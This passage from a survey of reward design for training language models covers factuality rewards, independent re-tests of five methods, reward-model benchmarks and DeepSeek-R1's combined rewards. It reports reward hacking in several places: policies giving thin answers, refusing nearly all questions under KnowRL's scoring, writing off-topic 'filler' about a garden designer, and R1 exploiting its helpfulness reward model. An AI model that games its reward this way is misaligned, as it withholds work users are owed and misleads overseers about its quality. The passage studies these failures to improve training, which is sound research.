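On biographies, where most of the model's claims had been wrong, this was a clear improvement. The policy made about ten fewer incorrect claims per answer and one more correct claim. On LongFact, the original answers were already about 90% correct, and the policy lost six correct claims to get rid of two incorrect ones. That could be worthwhile for a question about drug interactions, but in an introduction to a historical period it would remove a lot of useful material.

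Some of the gain also came from refusals. The trained Qwen3-4B models refused to answer about 30% of the biography questions. A refusal contains no claims, so Wang, Yang and colleagues counted it as fully correct. The share of fully correct biographies rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, and refusals could account for most of that increase.

On short trivia questions, MiMo also learned caution faster than accuracy. Its rate of wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps while its accuracy barely moved, and accuracy began to climb only after the error rate had levelled off. In a separate experiment, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model failed to recognise any unanswerable questions, so it had learned to follow the instruction rather than to be cautious in general.

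Wang, Yang and colleagues call the brief, uninformative answers reward hacking, and they tried two replacements for the penalty on thin content. The first gave a bonus when an LLM judge found the answer more informative than the untrained model's, but this barely increased the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge, which was supposed to ignore accuracy, kept favouring the shorter answers because the untrained model's long ones contained so many errors. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. It made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the three versions on every long-form benchmark.

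Meta's relevance term is quite similar to the first of these bonuses, yet Meta's policy ended up with more supported claims than it started with. One likely reason for the difference is the all-or-nothing rule. Others are that the two teams used different models and questions, and that Wang, Yang and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

There is also evidence that models can become more accurate without becoming less informative. *InFact* (2025) reports a training method that greatly reduced wrong answers on question-answering benchmarks without any major drop in the share of questions answered correctly. However, a short question usually has one answer, so withholding a wrong answer removes no correct information. In a long answer, a model that leaves out every doubtful claim also leaves out some that are true.

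### An independent re-test of five methods

The results so far come from the teams that designed the rewards. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods, including Meta's, which they call FactGRPO. They first followed each method's own set-up as closely as they could, but could not fully reproduce any of the five.

| Method | What the training rewards | Published result | Re-test |
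|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Precision on factual prompts, instruction following on others | 51.2% win rate against ordinary training | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Whole answers and single sentences that pass fact-checks | Gain of 24.8 points in a combined score for precision and detail | Loss of 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with some credit for refusing | Accuracy on attempted questions from 1.9% to 4.6% | From 2.0% to 5.7% |
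| FactGRPO | The formula above | Precision on biographies from 25.9% to 47.1% | From 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Correct short answers and appropriate refusals | Gain of 1.2 points in precision | Gain of 0.3 points |

FLAME's developers reported that training for factuality did not reduce helpfulness. When Amatya and colleagues re-tested it, FLAME made biographies 2.6 points more accurate than ordinary training did, compared with the published 5.6 points, but an LLM judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time. The original reward models were never released and the original judge is no longer available, so Amatya and colleagues used substitutes for both. They can't tell how much of the difference from the published results the substitutes caused.

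The FactAlign figure is for a model that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves, without the general-purpose data that the original method mixes in. The model that FactAlign's developers released did score 2.7 points higher than the model they started from.

KnowRL's published accuracy leaves out refusals, and by that measure its results seem to reproduce well. In the reproduction, the starting model attempted about 450 of 500 questions and got nine right. The trained model attempted 35 and got two right, so its accuracy on attempted questions nearly tripled even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

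KnowRL's reward encourages refusal. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a refusal earns 1. An attempt with probability p of being right scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which exceeds the 1 point for refusing only if p is above two-thirds. A model that is right about 2% of the time therefore does best by refusing nearly everything. Four of the five KnowRL training runs in the re-test ended with refusal rates of at least 97%. The fifth, which followed the published recipe, stayed near 0.2% despite this incentive.

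FAITH had a different problem. When asked for a biography, the untrained model wrote 274 words on average, while the FAITH model wrote three. The main cause was the earlier supervised training on short reference answers, which had already cut the answers to three words, and reward training left them at that length.

Amatya and colleagues then used each of the five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the resulting models with VeriScore. These are the results for 490 biographies. For the last column, a language model also judged whether each claim was relevant to the prompt.

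| Method | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision with relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH had the highest precision because its answers contained almost no claims. No other method significantly improved precision. FactGRPO achieved a small but significant gain in a score that combines filtered precision with detail, but the gain was no longer significant when the researchers slightly changed how many claims an answer needs for full marks.

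The re-test is weak evidence against Meta's method in particular. Amatya and colleagues ran about a tenth of the published training, 400 steps instead of about 3,700. They also trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and left the rest of the model fixed. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 over those steps, so the policy had hardly begun to optimise the formula. They ran each method once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

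A small change in reward also means most of FactGRPO's behaviour came from its supervised stage. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its accuracy was 18 points below the untrained model's. Nearly all of that drop happened before reward training started.

### True claims that do not answer the question

Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims, which they call *filler claims*, in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the policy wrote that it might have no information on him, explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three well-known ones. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China.

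The garden designer answer scored 0.93 on the first term of Meta's formula. An answer about the right person with the untrained model's average counts, 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6, would score 0.42. The garden designer answer came from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake, but at μ = 0.1 that term could raise the second answer's score only to 0.52. An honest "I don't know" scores 0 because it contains no claims. A policy with no information about a person therefore gets a higher reward by writing about something else, whereas under the all-or-nothing reward of Wang, Yang and colleagues it gets a higher reward by stopping.

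FactGRPO's 36% figure doesn't show that Meta's reward caused the filler, because the other methods that wrote long answers had filler in a larger share of biographies, up to 46%. The relevance filter also lowered FactGRPO's precision by only 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model. On a second set of factual questions, however, FactGRPO's precision fell more, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7. Better evidence that the reward encourages filler is that it rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. A model trained for longer could learn to exploit this, as models in Meta's own runs without the relevance term apparently did.

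In Meta's full-length experiment, adding the relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% despite its small weight. GRPO compares answers to the same question, and when their precision is similar, a relevance bonus of 0.1 can determine which answer scores higher. The bonus has less effect when GRPO compares a safe answer on another topic with a risky one on the right topic.

A more direct remedy is to give a claim no credit unless the asker needs it. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) require each part of an answer to be correct and necessary, and judge necessity with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. They were addressing the opposite mistake, which is to reward answers for covering the rubric without discouraging additions. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a policy trained for coverage won 22.1% of comparisons with the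 untrained model. The new reward raised this to 74.1%, with shorter answers and similar coverage.

### How much the scores depend on the checker

The checker's mistakes also affect a reward for accuracy. Two of the researchers on the re-test labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It therefore rarely rewards an unsupported claim but often penalises a supported one. The researchers also agreed with only 55% of the relevance filter's decisions to remove a claim, so there is probably less filler than the filtered scores suggest.

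The choice of evidence changed the scores more than any of the five training methods did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model when checked against web search results, but significantly above it when checked against Wikipedia. *MedScore* (2025) similarly found that the verification method greatly affects the factuality scores of medical answers.

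Splitting an answer into claims also introduces variation. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answer, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. *DnDScore* (2024) reports an average score of 33.0% with FActScore's original method, and 51.6% with a method that splits the text differently and checks each claim together with its context.

To score precision and detail together, researchers must also choose how many claims count as a complete response. Song and colleagues used the median across all the models in a comparison, so adding a model can change the others' scores. In the re-test, raising this number from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's score on the same biographies from 0.442 to 0.331. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting the number of supported claims directly.

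One way to limit the damage from wrong verdicts during training is to give less weight to verdicts that don't depend on the evidence. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim twice, once with all the evidence and once without the most relevant sentences. If the support score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the verdict depended on those sentences and counts heavily. If it falls only to 0.85, the checker would have accepted the claim almost regardless of the evidence, so the verdict counts for little. In a pilot test with three checkers, verdicts whose support scores changed more agreed more often with human labels. The weighting doesn't account for whether a claim is relevant to the topic, though, so a well-documented fact about garden designers could still receive full credit in a biography of Diego Suarez.

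## Testing reward models on human votes and on correct answers

A program that checks answers can also test an ordinary reward model by measuring how often the model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that combines this kind of test with one of how well the same reward model predicts human votes.

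### How PPE works

For the votes, the team used 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons between answers from 20 popular models. A reward model's accuracy is the share of votes, excluding ties, where it scores the voter's choice higher.

For correctness, the team used 2,555 prompts from five existing tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (precise instructions). For each prompt, a single language model wrote 32 answers, and a program marked each one right or wrong. The team discarded prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong. Because one model wrote all 32 answers, a reward model can't do well by recognising the style of a stronger model, the shortcut that Verhoeven and colleagues found in PRISM.

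*Pairwise accuracy* is how often the reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same prompt. Guessing gives 50%. *Best-of-K* is closer to how developers use a reward model. It draws K of the 32 answers at random, keeps the one with the highest score and checks whether that answer is correct. Averaged over many draws S, this gives

best-of-K score = average of g( the answer in S with the highest r(x, y) )

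where g is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose 16 of the 32 answers are correct, and a reward model ranks one wrong answer first, followed by all the correct ones. It orders 240 of the 256 possible pairs correctly, an accuracy of 94%, but its top pick is wrong. With a larger K, the reward model has more correct answers to choose from, but also more wrong answers it might overrate. When the reward model InternLM2-7B chose among answers by Claude 3 Haiku, its picks were correct 56.5% of the time at the best value of K, but only 46.2% with all 32 answers.

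### Different rankings for votes and correctness

The table shows nine reward models and a baseline that favours the longer answer. The last column comes from a training experiment described below.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Pairwise accuracy on correctness | Best-of-K | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 65.0% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 57.9% | 1209 |
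| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 56.6% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 57.3% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 59.8% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 61% | 56.7% | 1189 |
| Length baseline | 59.8% | 46% | 47.3% | not trained |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 57.4% | 1172 |
| OffsetBias | 59.1% | 64% | 59.7% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 54.7% | 1173 |

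The length baseline agreed with more votes than three of the nine reward models did, although it does not check which answer is right. On correctness, it did worse than guessing overall, but only because of the programming test, MBPP-Plus, where the longer program was usually wrong. It scored 31% on that test and between 48% and 52% on the other four.

The programming test also explains why OffsetBias ranks eighth of the nine on votes but second on correctness. It scored 74% on MBPP-Plus, the highest of any reward model, while Nemotron-4-340B scored 49%. OffsetBias ranks eighth when the other four tests are averaged. Being retrained to reduce bias may have helped it on MBPP-Plus, where longer answers are more likely to be wrong.

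Accuracy on votes varies little, partly because votes are hard to predict. Even a group of LLM judges voting together reached only 68.6%. Some of the agreement with voters also comes from a shared preference for longer answers. Athene-RM-70B agreed with 55.8% of votes when the shorter answer won, compared with 66.6% overall. For another reward model, Starling-RM-34B, the figures were 39.2% and 62.9%. Only Nemotron-4-340B did better when the shorter answer won (62.7%, compared with 59.3% overall).

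### Which measures predicted votes for the trained policies

Frick and colleagues tested which measures matter for training by using each of the nine reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and another, drawn at random, became the rejected one. Over six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and three models without this training, not knowing which model wrote which answer.

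The original model scored 1178. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216. On this Elo-type scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons with the original model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error.

A reward model's accuracy on votes was the best single predictor of its policy's score. Across the nine policies in the table, the correlation with the score was about 0.71 for accuracy on votes and 0.60 for pairwise accuracy on correctness. With only nine policies, that difference could easily be chance. The comparison also favours the vote measure, because the policies' scores came from votes on the same website. When the team adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the vote measures became slightly less predictive, while the correctness measures predicted just as well as before.

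Measures that average over many votes were a misleading guide to how well a reward model would train a policy. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 original models almost exactly as voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on single votes, and the policy trained with it finished near the bottom. Errors on single pairs can cancel out in a ranking of models, but they still affect the policy because it learns from the single pairs.

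Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its worst categories was a better predictor of how much people liked the resulting policy than its average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. The experiment didn't test whether a reward model that recognises correct answers also makes its policy more accurate, and different strengths might matter when training with PPO.

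### A plain correct answer against a polished wrong one

PPE compares answers as the models happened to write them, while *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies the style on purpose. In one example, a reward model gives 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raises its score to 4.66, above the correct answer's.

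RM-Bench contains about 1,330 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so the two differ less than they would if a strong model had written one and a weak model the other. Each answer comes in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has a more elaborate style than the incorrect one in the three *easy* comparisons, the same style in the three *normal* ones, and a less elaborate style in the three *hard* ones.

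A reward model that judged only correctness would do equally well at all three levels. In the original tests of nearly 40 reward models, leading models averaged 46.6% on the hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. The best model averaged about 70% across all levels.

The hard comparisons pair answers of very different lengths, especially in chat, where a correct answer of about 40 tokens can be paired with an incorrect one of nearly 490. The longer answer may contain one planted error among many true and useful statements. Careful raters sometimes choose the fuller answer in such a case, as the disputed summaries of the wedding-dress post showed. A reward model that scores low on the hard comparisons is therefore poor at identifying correct answers, but it might still predict raters' choices well.

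### One correct answer among four

The original *RewardBench* (2024), whose pairs cover chat, reasoning and safety, is now mainly of historical interest because leading models score around 95% on it. Frick and colleagues found that, among the top reward models, the higher a model scored on RewardBench, the less people tended to like the policy trained with it.

Models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original *RewardBench*. The newer test has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In most of the test, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four.

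The domains include factuality, mathematics, safety and "focus", which tests whether an answer stays on topic. A small set called "ties" has questions with several good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every correct colour should outscore every wrong one, by more than the correct colours differ from each other. If the correct colours scored very differently, training would push the policy towards one of them arbitrarily.

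The table gives results for two reward models and one LLM judge, from the ranking published with the benchmark.

| Scorer | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 98.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 79.9% | 50.0% | 77.0% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 79.5% | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 80.5% |

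Precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", were the hardest for all three. Staying on topic was easy for the reward models, which fits the evidence that they learn relevance well from preference training.

The factuality scores may be too high. Malik and colleagues labeled an answer as accurate or inaccurate only when two language models agreed, and they checked only some of the labels by hand. The test didn't count errors that either model missed, and these are probably the subtle ones that a reward model would miss too. Some of the inaccurate answers also came from models instructed to make mistakes.

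A high score on RewardBench 2 doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7% on it, but only 54.8% on PPE's correctness half and 52.3% on its human votes, where guessing gives 50%. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-K results well but PPO results less reliably. A policy trained with PPO could do much worse if its reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy, even if the reward model scored high on the benchmark.

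### Scores from 2026

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on users' follow-up messages to a chatbot instead of preference pairs. A language model graded the messages from outright rejection to satisfaction, which produced 186,000 graded answers. The table compares the WildReward models with older reward models trained on preferences.

| Reward model | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | PPE votes | PPE correctness |
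|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% | 64.2% | 63.2% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| WildReward-4B | 82.0% | 77.0% | 68.6% | 61.6% | 63.6% |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% | 62.5% | 65.6% |

WildReward-8B did worse than the two 70-billion-parameter models on votes and on the easy comparisons, but better on correctness and much better on the hard comparisons. Peng and colleagues think this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. A user who has tried an answer may well notice errors that a voter comparing two texts would miss.

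The base model is another possible explanation, because WildReward starts from Qwen3, which is newer than its rivals' base models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B also starts from Qwen3 but was trained on preference pairs. Wang and colleagues' *Diffusion Reward Models* lists it at 75.1% on PPE correctness and 82.6% on RM-Bench overall, while WildReward-8B's three RM-Bench scores average 77.2%. Given a strong base model and suitable data, preference pairs can therefore produce a reward model that judges correctness better than the one trained on users' complaints.

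Users' complaints also need filtering. People often object when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels where this had happened. Without these corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on requests where it should score refusals higher fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Movva and colleagues had found a similarly large effect when they relabelled 1,000 LMArena votes.

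Wang and colleagues built a reward model that returns a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. It turns random noise into a score, guided by the text, and does this 32 times, after which the scores are averaged. Trained on the same data as ArmoRM, it reached 63.8% on PPE correctness, compared with ArmoRM's 61.4%, and 62.5% on votes, compared with 60.6%. On JudgeBench, another test of correctness, the paper's table shows it behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Wang and colleagues claim in the text that it beat both.

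The spread of scores helps identify doubtful choices. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of MATH prompts on which the top two answers were hardest to separate, the share of correct picks rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, it rose only from 44.7% to 48.3%. A perfect scorer choosing from all 32 answers would reach 100%, so the reward model still missed an available correct answer on more than half of the remaining GPQA prompts.

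General-purpose language models used as judges now do much better on some of these tests. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.8% on RM-Bench for Gemini 3 Flash and 91.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so an elaborate style now rarely misleads the best judges. The same models score lower on PPE, at 76.4% and 69.0%, though part of PPE consists of human votes, which no scorer can predict perfectly.

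### Knowledge, style cues and reasoning

A reward model may recognise a correct answer because its base model had already learned the facts. Consistent with this, a larger base model seems to help most where scoring requires knowledge. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger one did better on factuality (81.3% against 74.3%) and mathematics (69.9% against 61.7%), but worse on focus and slightly worse on safety. In PPE, Athene-RM-70B beat the 8-billion-parameter version by 7 points on correctness but only 2 on human votes.

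The base model also affects scores when reward models are the same size. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models in the RewardBench 2 table come from the same series, but the one based on Llama scored about 5 points higher on factuality and 16 points higher on precise instructions than the one based on Qwen3. Their mathematics scores were almost equal.

Style cues can produce a good score without any knowledge of which answers are correct. On MBPP-Plus, a baseline that scores longer programs higher had an AUC of 0.33, where AUC is the chance that a correct program gets a higher score than an incorrect one. Reversing the baseline to favor shorter programs would give 0.67, slightly more than the 0.66 of Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model overall. A reward model could therefore appear to judge code well just by preferring short programs. On RM-Bench, the drop from easy to hard comparisons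 measures how much a reward model depends on style. The drop was 38 points for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and 14 for WildReward-8B, so WildReward-8B depends on style less but still depends on it.

Keeping the model fixed and changing only how it judges can separate knowledge from reasoning. Frick and colleagues ran several language models as judges, each with two prompts. The prompt from Arena-Hard, a test of chat models, tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given, while AlpacaEval's prompt asks only for a ranking. The table lists accuracy with AlpacaEval's prompt first, then accuracy with Arena-Hard's.

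| Judge | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% / 86% | 56% / 63% | 52% / 54% | 65.3% / 67.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% / 81% | 53% / 57% | 52% / 54% | 62.8% / 66.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66% / 73% | 56% / 56% | 52% / 58% | 65.3% / 64.3% |

Accuracy rose by up to 23 points in mathematics, where a judge can work out the answer and compare, but much less on GPQA, where a judge that can't solve the question gains little from trying. This is what one would expect if solving the problem first helps, though the prompts also differ in other ways. A low score from a judge that answers at once therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

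Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on judges that write a critique before choosing, all trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model. One kind solved the task first, and another compared the answers on many criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. After supervised training, the judge that solved first scored 72.8% on questions of correctness and 65.9% on questions of preference, while the judge that used many criteria scored 70.2% and 69.3%. After further training on which answer was right or preferred, both scored 71.0% on preference, but the judge that solved first still scored higher on correctness (77.7% against 71.5%).

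## Combining answer checks, learned preferences and written criteria

A program can check the answer to an equation but not the quality of a condolence letter, so developers of general assistants need more than one kind of reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, combined several to train R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, which Guo, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

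### DeepSeek-R1: a different reward for each kind of prompt

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. For R1 itself, DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for tasks where a program could check the answer and used reward models for other tasks.

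| Prompts | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Final answer matches the known result |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Program passes hidden tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Chosen option is correct |
| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Automatic check |
| General, helpfulness | 66,000 | Reward model trained on preference pairs |
| General, harmlessness | 12,000 | Reward model trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels |

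The programming data also included 8,000 bugs to fix. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

DeepSeek scores responses to each prompt with either a rule or a reward model, so it never had to decide how many missing steps are as bad as one error. The helpfulness reward model's scores still reflect that tradeoff. No program checks answers to the factual questions among the general prompts, so the reward for an answer about renewing a passport would depend entirely on learned preferences.

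DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, judged the helpfulness pairs instead of human raters. It judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the verdicts. DeepSeek kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, to ensure the difference was meaningful. The judge followed the Arena-Hard prompt described earlier, which also includes instructions to correct mistakes, favour helpful, relevant and concise answers, and identify missing information. The reward model therefore learned how one language model weighs accuracy, completeness and relevance.

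DeepSeek also balanced the data so that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall. Length therefore didn't generally predict which answer was preferred, although longer answers could still win on some topics and lose on others. The final 66,000 pairs used only prompts that didn't call for step-by-step reasoning.

The helpfulness reward model scores only the final summary that the user reads. If it also scored the reasoning, the policy could raise its reward by making its reasoning look pleasant, perhaps at the expense of solving the problem. The harmlessness reward model scores both the reasoning and the summary, because the reasoning can contain dangerous material even if the summary doesn't.

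### What the combined stage changed

The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400. When these rewards were used for more steps, the policy began to exploit the helpfulness reward model. Its reward kept rising while its results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, gives the compatible explanation that rule-based training has to establish the fragile reasoning skills before preference rewards become feasible.

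The table compares this stage with an earlier one that used only rules for accuracy, format and consistent language. Between the two stages, DeepSeek retrained the model on about 800,000 example answers.

| Test | Rules only, before → after | Combined stage, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% → 74.0% | 78.1% → 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 94.2% → 95.9% | 95.4% → 97.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 → 1687 | 1746 → 2029 |
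| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 17.8% → 28.2% | 24.9% → 30.1% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 50.1% → 55.8% | 62.1% → 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0% → 73.2% | 75.6% → 92.3% |

The combined stage raised the two chat scores by 25.5 and 16.7 points without reducing accuracy in mathematics or programming. Preference rewards probably caused most of the chat gain, since rules alone had raised one score by only 5.7 points and lowered the other. But the stage also included 1,300 steps without preference rewards, which could explain the better Codeforces rating. Factual recall improved on SimpleQA but fell from 66.9% to 63.7% on its Chinese counterpart.

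The Arena-Hard gain may overstate the improvement. DeepSeek labeled its preference pairs using that test's judging prompt, so the policy learned to satisfy much the same instructions that the test's judge follows. The test's judge was a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, and it saw only the final summaries. There is also some evidence from human votes, which put R1 in joint first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking in late January 2025. However, these votes can't show which training stage was responsible for this result.

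### A small preference reward beside fact-checks

DeepSeek combined its rewards across prompts, but a developer can also combine them when scoring a single answer. Baidu did this in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), using a method for long factual answers called Dual-Fact Alignment.

The team first asks the untrained model each question eight times and extracts the claims from its answers. A checking model compares them with Wikipedia, and the supported claims become a checklist after the team removes duplicates and unimportant items. During training, a program marks each item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two rewards follow from these marks:

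- recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)
- precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

Suppose the checklist has ten items. A short answer states two correctly and omits the rest, so its recall is 0.2 and its precision is 1. A fuller answer states six correctly, contradicts one and omits three, so its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 0.86. Precision alone favours the short answer. In a version that used only the checklist, Li and colleagues gave recall a weight of one-third and precision two-thirds, which gives the fuller answer a score of 0.77 and the short one 0.73.

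An answer can also contain claims that aren't on the checklist. A small model, trained on the supported and refuted claims, estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the average of these estimates is a third reward. The full formula takes a weighted average of the three factual rewards, then adds 0.1 times a preference reward model's score, a penalty for excessive length and a term for the required format.

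The preference reward model is meant to keep answers readable. Its role is similar to that of Meta's relevance term, but its score reflects learned preferences instead of a direct comparison by an LLM judge. The effect of the 0.1 depends on how widely the preference scores vary. In the example above, a lead of 0.4 on the preference score would be enough to reverse the order of the two answers.

Li and colleagues report that their method achieved the best balance of precision and recall among those they compared, while rewards based on precision alone consistently reduced recall. Still, the checklist can include only facts that the untrained model produced at least once, so if all eight of its answers omit the waiting time for a passport, the policy gets no recall credit for adding it.

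### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can include that waiting time even if the model never mentioned it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI turned such lists of criteria into a training reward. Their rubrics covered about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

Language models wrote these criteria, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science, after reading a reference answer that stood in for an expert. They labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so that an answer gains by avoiding the mistake. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

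(sum of weight × mark) / (sum of weights)

A rubric with one criterion, "the final answer is correct", gives the same reward as an ordinary answer check.

A man with liver disease might ask how much paracetamol he can take for a cold. Answer A correctly gives the usual adult maximum but nothing else. Answer B covers everything else he needs but wrongly gives the maximum as 6 grams.

| Criterion | Quality | Weight | A | B |
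|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 4 grams in 24 hours as the usual adult maximum | Correctness | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol | Completeness | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains that liver disease may call for a lower limit | Context | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Tells him to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking any | Practical usefulness | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | | 0.34 | 0.66 |

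The rubric shows what each answer lacks, which a preference label does not. Its criteria are also specific to this question, whereas HelpSteer's five attributes are the same for every prompt. An answer that met all four criteria would score 1, so training would reward adding the warning to A and correcting the dose in B.

Yet the rubric gives the higher reward to B, which recommends a dangerous dose. The criterion for stating the correct maximum dose would need a weight above 1.9, the sum of the other three weights, for B to score lower. A developer could instead make the correct dose a requirement, so that an answer with the wrong dose scores 0 whatever else it contains.

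Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single grade from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed sum, but it hides how the judge weighed the criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way and compared it with policies trained on a judge's grades without a rubric. The table shows results for 1,000 HealthBench prompts held out from training.

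| What the judge received in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric from HealthBench's physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

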